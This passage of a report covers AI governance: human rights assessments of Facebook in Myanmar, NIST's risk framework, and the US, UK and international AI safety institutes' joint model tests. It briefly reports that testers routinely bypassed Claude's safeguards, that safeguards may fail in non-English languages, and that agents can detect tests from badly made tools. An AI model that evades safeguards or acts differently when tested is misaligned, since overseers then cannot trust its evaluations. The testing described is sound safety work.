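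Latonero and Agarwal's second condition is that assessments take place at each stage from design to maintenance. Developers retrain models and feed them new data, so a study done before launch goes out of date. If the only study comes after launch, it is too late to protect the first victims, and the business may already depend on the product, which makes it harder to withdraw or redesign.

To show why assessors need technical methods, the paper cites a 2018 test of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. Systems from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ did worse on women than on men, worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, and especially badly on darker-skinned women. An assessor who compared only men with women, or only light skin with dark, would have underestimated the problem. The paper recommends checking combinations of characteristics such as ethnicity, age and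 refugee status. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and in small groups some differences will appear by chance. Assessors need to know the local history to decide which groups to check first.

Latonero and Agarwal argue that even if nobody can prove what a complex algorithm caused, assessors conducting an HRIA can still find that a company contributed to a harm or was linked to it. They ask developers to document their choices. Records of the training data might show, for example, that a model had learned from data about people's religion. When companies refuse access, civil society groups could try to run assessments from outside, but Latonero and Agarwal admit that nobody yet knows how well this would work.

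French law has required large companies to carry out human rights due diligence since 2017. The paper favours a mix of compulsory and voluntary measures and repeats Ruggie's warning that vague rules would encourage "self-defined standards and storytelling by firms".

### Was it ethics washing?

"Ethics washing" is the use of ethical language or procedures to look accountable without changing anything important. Latonero and Agarwal worry that HRIAs could be used this way, and companies have a reason to advertise them. In 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited independent human rights assessments as evidence that the company's principles were more than words on paper.

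The Myanmar case gives some support to the charge. Facebook paid for BSR's study, which cleared it of contributing to hate speech. BSR relied partly on information from the company, and its remit did not include checking how well Facebook's policies worked in practice. Several recommendations began with "continue", and some would have expanded the business, such as bringing Facebook's online marketplace and digital payments to Myanmar. When Facebook published the study, it listed steps it had already taken in response, including a separate policy on moderation and human rights and more Burmese-speaking reviewers. According to Latonero and Agarwal, none of these steps involved re-examining its algorithms or business model.

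Other facts count against it. Facebook published the whole report without redactions, including an interviewee's remark that the company cared more about "repairing its reputation on Capitol Hill" than about Myanmar. BSR told Facebook to interpret its rules on dangerous misinformation more strictly and to preserve deleted posts as evidence for investigators. Facebook also made changes while the study was under way. In August 2018 it banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. Its own systems found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of that year, up from 13% at the end of 2017, but that figure doesn't show how much hate speech stayed up.

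BSR's study led to more moderation and gave Facebook's critics a public list of recommendations against which to check the company's conduct, so "ethics washing" is probably too harsh a label. But its narrow scope shielded the algorithm, the most profitable part of the product, from scrutiny. Nonnecke and Dawson (2021), in *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, warn that unclear scope and methods could lead assessments to perpetuate the harms they are meant to reduce. This can happen without bad faith. BSR followed a respectable method that did not require it to examine the algorithm.

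### NIST's framework and the State Department's profile

After the paper, Latonero worked on a different tool for similar problems, the voluntary guide in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office* quotes him as saying that he did this with NIST's trustworthy AI team. A NIST programme (2022) also lists him as moderator of a workshop panel on how the framework fitted with other approaches to AI risk. Neither source attributes any part of the framework's text to him.

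The framework divides the work into four functions. Under "Govern", an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under "Map", it studies the setting in which it will use the system and makes a first decision on whether to proceed. Under "Measure", it tests the system and monitors its effects, and under "Manage", it decides which risks to deal with and how. The framework also uses the idea of a sociotechnical system. Nelson (2022), who then led the White House science office, praised the draft in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the AI Risk Management Framework Workshop* for treating a system's social side as equally important in judging its risk.

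The framework is stronger than BSR's assessment on timing and testing. An organisation that followed it would have studied Myanmar before launch and tested News Feed then and regularly afterwards. An HRIA is stronger on standards and responsibility. Its list of rights comes from treaties, while an organisation using the framework weighs its own values alongside those of society and the law. Under "Manage", the organisation may also rank risks partly by its available resources. An HRIA ranks risks by severity and covers whether the company caused or contributed to a harm, and what it therefore owes the victims.

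The U.S. State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, published in July 2024, matches steps in human rights due diligence to the framework's four functions. Several of its recommendations would have been good advice for Facebook in 2013. Under "Map", organisations should consult the people a system could affect before they design it, and consider the special risks of using it in a conflict. Under "Measure", they should bring in independent assessors or experts who didn't build the system. Under "Manage", they should give people whose rights have been harmed a way to seek redress.

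The profile's recommendation to check that a system brings a net benefit fits less well with Latonero and Agarwal's argument. Facebook in Myanmar might have passed that check. Several of BSR's interviewees credited it with greatly expanding free speech, and millions of people used it without harm. Under an HRIA, those benefits couldn't make up for helping to incite attacks on a minority. The State Department partly addresses this by adding that the remaining risks must not include "undue" risks to human rights, but it doesn't define "undue".

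No known source links Latonero to the profile, which lists no individual authors and doesn't mention him. The profile is easy to confuse with the standards plan he co-wrote, which came out in the same month and cites it.

Neither the framework nor the profile was ever binding. In January 2025 the profile was still on the State Department's main website, and NIST recommended it on its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page as a practical guide. By September the department had moved it to an archive of Biden-era pages that it no longer updates. Organisations can still use it in 2026, but as a previous administration's advice. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, and it is unclear whether NIST has done so.

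## Work with the UK institute and the international network

The US AI Safety Institute's closest foreign partnership was already in place when Latonero's post became public. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed an agreement between their institutes on 1 April 2024. Donelan told MPs about it on 16 April, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Latonero's post was announced the same day. He inherited the agreement, and no known source records him taking part in the negotiations.

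### The agreement with Britain

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the terms. US AISI and UK AISI planned to develop a shared approach to testing models and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do research together, consider exchanging staff, and share information as far as the law and their contracts allowed. Both governments wanted similar arrangements with other countries, as well as international standards for safety testing. This work was close to the job Latonero was about to start. Nearly every term describes what the institutes "intend" to do, and the joint test is the only measurable promise.

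The agreement took effect immediately. In ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who ran the AI company Iris.ai, welcomed it but wanted more countries involved, particularly in Europe.

### Joint tests of Claude and o1

In November and December 2024, the two institutes published the results of their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They had already shared their findings with the developers.

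Although the evaluation was joint, the institutes ran "separate but complementary" tests, each with its own tasks, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The cybersecurity results in that report and in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* show how much the choice of tasks mattered. US AISI used 40 public hacking challenges, while UK AISI used 47, most of them private, and reported the share solved at "apprentice" level.

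| Model tested | US AISI: score | US AISI: best comparison model | UK AISI: score | UK AISI: best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

Claude did slightly worse than the best comparison model on the American challenges and better on the British ones. The results for o1 were the reverse. Claude's deficit on the American test was one challenge out of 40, and NIST warns that small differences may be noise. The gaps for o1 were ten points in each direction, which is harder to dismiss, although ten points on the American test is only four challenges. The model also solved three cryptography problems that no comparison model had solved. A government that saw only one institute's figures could have badly misjudged how o1 compared with its rivals. This is a good reason to have two institutes, but it also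 means that they didn't yet have the common scale Kelly wanted.

Both institutes found that they could bypass Claude's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. US AISI did so in most cases with publicly known techniques, and UK AISI did so routinely with a mixture of public and private ones. UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so the two institutes' results in that area could not be compared. US AISI reported that Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use bioinformatics software.

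Both institutes called the findings preliminary, since they had limited time with each model. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools, so the testers had to adjust their prompts and help it recover from errors. A better-prepared one might have scored higher. The published summaries credit the two institutes and name no staff.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began with a sentence in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union endorsed at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The statement ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. It suggests that cooperation might include sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*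 (2024) points out that the statement set no specific goals and no mechanism for reaching them.

Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but the list of Network members that Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September left both out and added Kenya. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Commerce and State Departments hosted their first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and US AISI chaired it. NIST's official account, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, doesn't mention Latonero, although the meeting fell within his duties.

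The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four priorities in their mission statement: research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. They described themselves as "technical organisations". The Network can only offer methods that its members or their governments may decide to use, and it can't fine a company or keep a model off the market.

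The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, but it also had to draw up codes of practice under the EU's AI Act for the developers of the most powerful models. CSIS noted that nearly all of those developers were American and that the office might borrow from the Network's work if it was ready in time. It therefore advised Washington to value its membership alongside the office. A method that the Network's engineers agreed on as good science could become a legal requirement in Europe.

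### The first joint test

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the Network's first joint test in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, so the exercise also fits the joint test that the UK and US had promised each other in April. The aim was to learn how to test together, and the teams accepted benchmarks that were already too easy for good models (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

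The first benchmark, which NIST describes as general academic knowledge, consisted of school mathematics problems. The second tested for hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. The model read a passage and answered questions about it, including some that the passage didn't answer. The score for this test, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it falls when an answer includes wrong material or leaves out right material.

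| Institute | Mathematics | Reading (F1) | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In mathematics, all three teams showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but their first results were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the text and how long the model's reasoning could be. After the teams corrected these settings, the scores nearly matched, although the British and American margins of error still didn't quite overlap.

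The scores differed because the American team chose to spend extra time improving its prompt, and it finished 9.4 points above the British team. It had changed both the instructions and the style of reasoning, so it is unclear which change helped. Neither score is wrong, because the American one is closer to what a careful user can get from the model and the British one to what a casual user will get. But if a regulator had required a score of 80%, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the British one. Any agreement on the scale, which Kelly and Allen had discussed that summer, would also have to cover the prompt.

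Only the US team ran the model on the third benchmark, using questions in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, even for questions in other languages, which may have made the gap look wider. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

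### Six criteria for assessing risk

A test score becomes useful when someone decides what it implies about risk. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets six criteria for that step:

1. Actionable: the assessment should lead to countermeasures, for example by comparing the risk with a limit that the assessors set beforehand.
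2. Transparent: assessors should disclose their methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow.
3. Comprehensive: they should use several methods and connect a model's abilities to harm in the real world, including the effects of mass adoption.
4. Multistakeholder: social scientists, civil society and people whom the system may directly affect should take part.
5. Iterative: assessors should repeat the work at regular intervals, both before and after release.
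6. Reproducible: outside evaluators should be able to repeat the assessment and check it.

Latonero and Agarwal had asked for several of these things in 2021, including assessment throughout a product's life and a role for affected people. That overlap doesn't show that Latonero influenced the text. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Office coordinated the statement with the UK. The statement also differs from the human-rights approach in an important way, because it lets each member make its own "risk-benefit trade-offs" and doesn't identify any harm as too serious for benefits to outweigh.

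### Research money and the USAID share

Before the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations pledged "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound or video). The concerns included sexual images of children, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and fraud by impersonation.

NIST lists pledges of $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea, $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), $3 million from the Knight Foundation, about $1.42 million a year from Australia, $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropies support, and $250,000 from the Omidyar Network. The pledges total about $11.3 million with one year of South Korea's funding, or about $16.7 million with all four. Both totals include one year of Australia's funding, which had no end date.

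Even the smaller figure is generous, because USAID's money was for "safe and responsible AI" in its partner countries in general, and research on synthetic content was only one of the things it could pay for. In February 2025, the Trump administration cancelled thousands of USAID grants and awards, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* describes cancelled AI projects, including a programme with Mozilla to teach responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and elsewhere. No public account of the $3.8 million has come to light, but the pledge was for a fiscal year that still had seven months to run when the cancellations came, so much of it was probably never spent. Without the pledge, the first-year total is about $7.5 million.

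### Where human rights enter

The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the main text from the leaders in Seoul, calls for cooperation to protect democratic values, the rule of law, human rights and privacy. The term "human rights" does not appear in the annexed statement that founded the Network, or in the Network's own mission statement and risk criteria. The mission statement builds only on the annex, and Kenya signed neither the annex nor the declaration, so the declaration's commitments may not extend to the whole Network, even if the annex could be read as taking them on.

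The Network's language on inclusion covers some of the same issues, but it is mostly about countries. The members promise to share information and tools so that more of the world can take part in the science. This could help a Kenyan laboratory, but it would not directly help a Kenyan harmed by a model. The risk criteria go further by giving affected people a say, but they don't mention a remedy, which is essential under the UN Guiding Principles.

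The Network's second joint test, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This work comes closest to Latonero's earlier concerns. If a model refuses to help with a fraud in English but assists in Swahili, Swahili speakers have less protection, which a human rights lawyer would call unequal treatment. Facebook had a similar problem in Myanmar, where it had to find more reviewers who could read Burmese. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the test, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department lists nine of the ten members as taking part, all except the United States. It gives no reason for the absence, but the results came out three weeks after President Trump took office.

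It's unclear why the founding texts avoid the term "human rights". The US government had no general objection to it in 2024, since the standards plan that Latonero co-wrote that July suggested human rights agreements as common ground. The drafters may have thought that engineers would cooperate more easily if they left such questions to diplomats.

### Criticism from two sides

Some critics wanted the Network to take on more. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) summarises a meeting that US AISI's leaders and staff held with academics and campaigners in September 2024. Participants found the Network's aims unclear and asked what powers it would have. They worried that officials were concentrating on national security at the expense of harms that AI was already causing, such as bias in language models.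 They also wanted anthropologists and other social scientists to help design the tests. One participant argued that safety depends on who uses a model and in what setting, so it isn't a property of the model itself. Latonero and Agarwal had made nearly the same point about Facebook. Latonero's former employer, Data & Society, took part, but the summary lists only organisations, so it doesn't show whether he attended.

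The November documents addressed some of these objections. The members set out their priorities, asked for social scientists in risk assessment, and made synthetic content, a present harm, one of their first subjects. But the first joint test examined a model on its own, outside any setting in which people use it. On the day the San Francisco meeting opened, US AISI also announced a taskforce with defence, intelligence and other agencies to test AI for national security risks, so its emphasis had hardly changed. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) instead proposed separate multidisciplinary dialogues alongside the technical Network.

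Others wanted the Network to do less. LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, advised the members to stay out of contentious policy debates and act as technical experts, not regulators. CSIS warned that meetings take up the time of a small group of qualified officials, who already had to deal with AI initiatives at the G7, the UN, the OECD and elsewhere. The Network has mostly taken this narrower course. That left out much that Latonero had once cared about, but it probably also helped the Network survive a change of government in Washington, because a method for scoring answers is unlikely to provoke a political fight.

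LaRivee also objected that the membership leaned towards rich Western countries, and asked whether Chinese experts might join the technical discussions. China did not attend the San Francisco meeting, and TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in a recorded message against letting the Chinese Communist Party write the rules. In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members.

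### A new name and a new coordinator

When the directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, they considered dropping the Network's original name, after the British and American institutes had changed theirs. The head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that some members had blocked the idea. The members agreed to keep working together while their governments' policies diverged. The group photograph from this meeting is the only known source that connects Latonero to the Network by name, and nobody has reported whether he supported the name change.

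The members also published a third joint test in Vancouver, this time on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. Agents proved harder to test than chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that testers must study each step an agent takes, because it can reason unsafely and still reach a harmless result. An agent can also tell from badly made tools that it is being tested.

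In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and this time adopted the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes it to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. That is hardly the whole explanation, given that the proposal followed the rebranding in London and Washington. In practice the members went on doing what they had done since the Llama test. Their stated purpose has changed more, from minimising harm towards building the trust that helps businesses and governments adopt AI.

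Britain became the Network's coordinator, a change Yoo had foreshadowed in a July interview. The United States kept considerable influence. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 NIST said CAISI would continue to advocate for "U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

### The Network's work in 2026

The members published eight points of agreement that month. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and check the transcripts for faults. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. The members couldn't settle how much to disclose about dangerous abilities, or how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it.

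The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance document (NAAIMES, 2026). It is for third-party evaluators, the outside specialists who test models for companies and governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the guidance's advice on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability, recording settings and scoring rules, and finding bugs. Much of this advice would have spared the three teams trouble with Llama in 2024. The guidance builds on a NIST document about automated testing, so the American institute's methods have spread abroad, which was roughly the aim set out in Latonero's job description, though Britain coordinated the work.

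The guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores each answer without direct human judgement (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). This makes it cheap to compare many models. But affected people, whose involvement was a goal of the 2024 criteria, have little role except when evaluators choose what to test.

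Three members published papers on the questions left open in February. Canada's institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results will inform, and to run quick tests before expensive ones. Singapore's paper covered testing whole systems in realistic conditions, which partly answers the objection from 2024 that safety depends on the setting. The members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.
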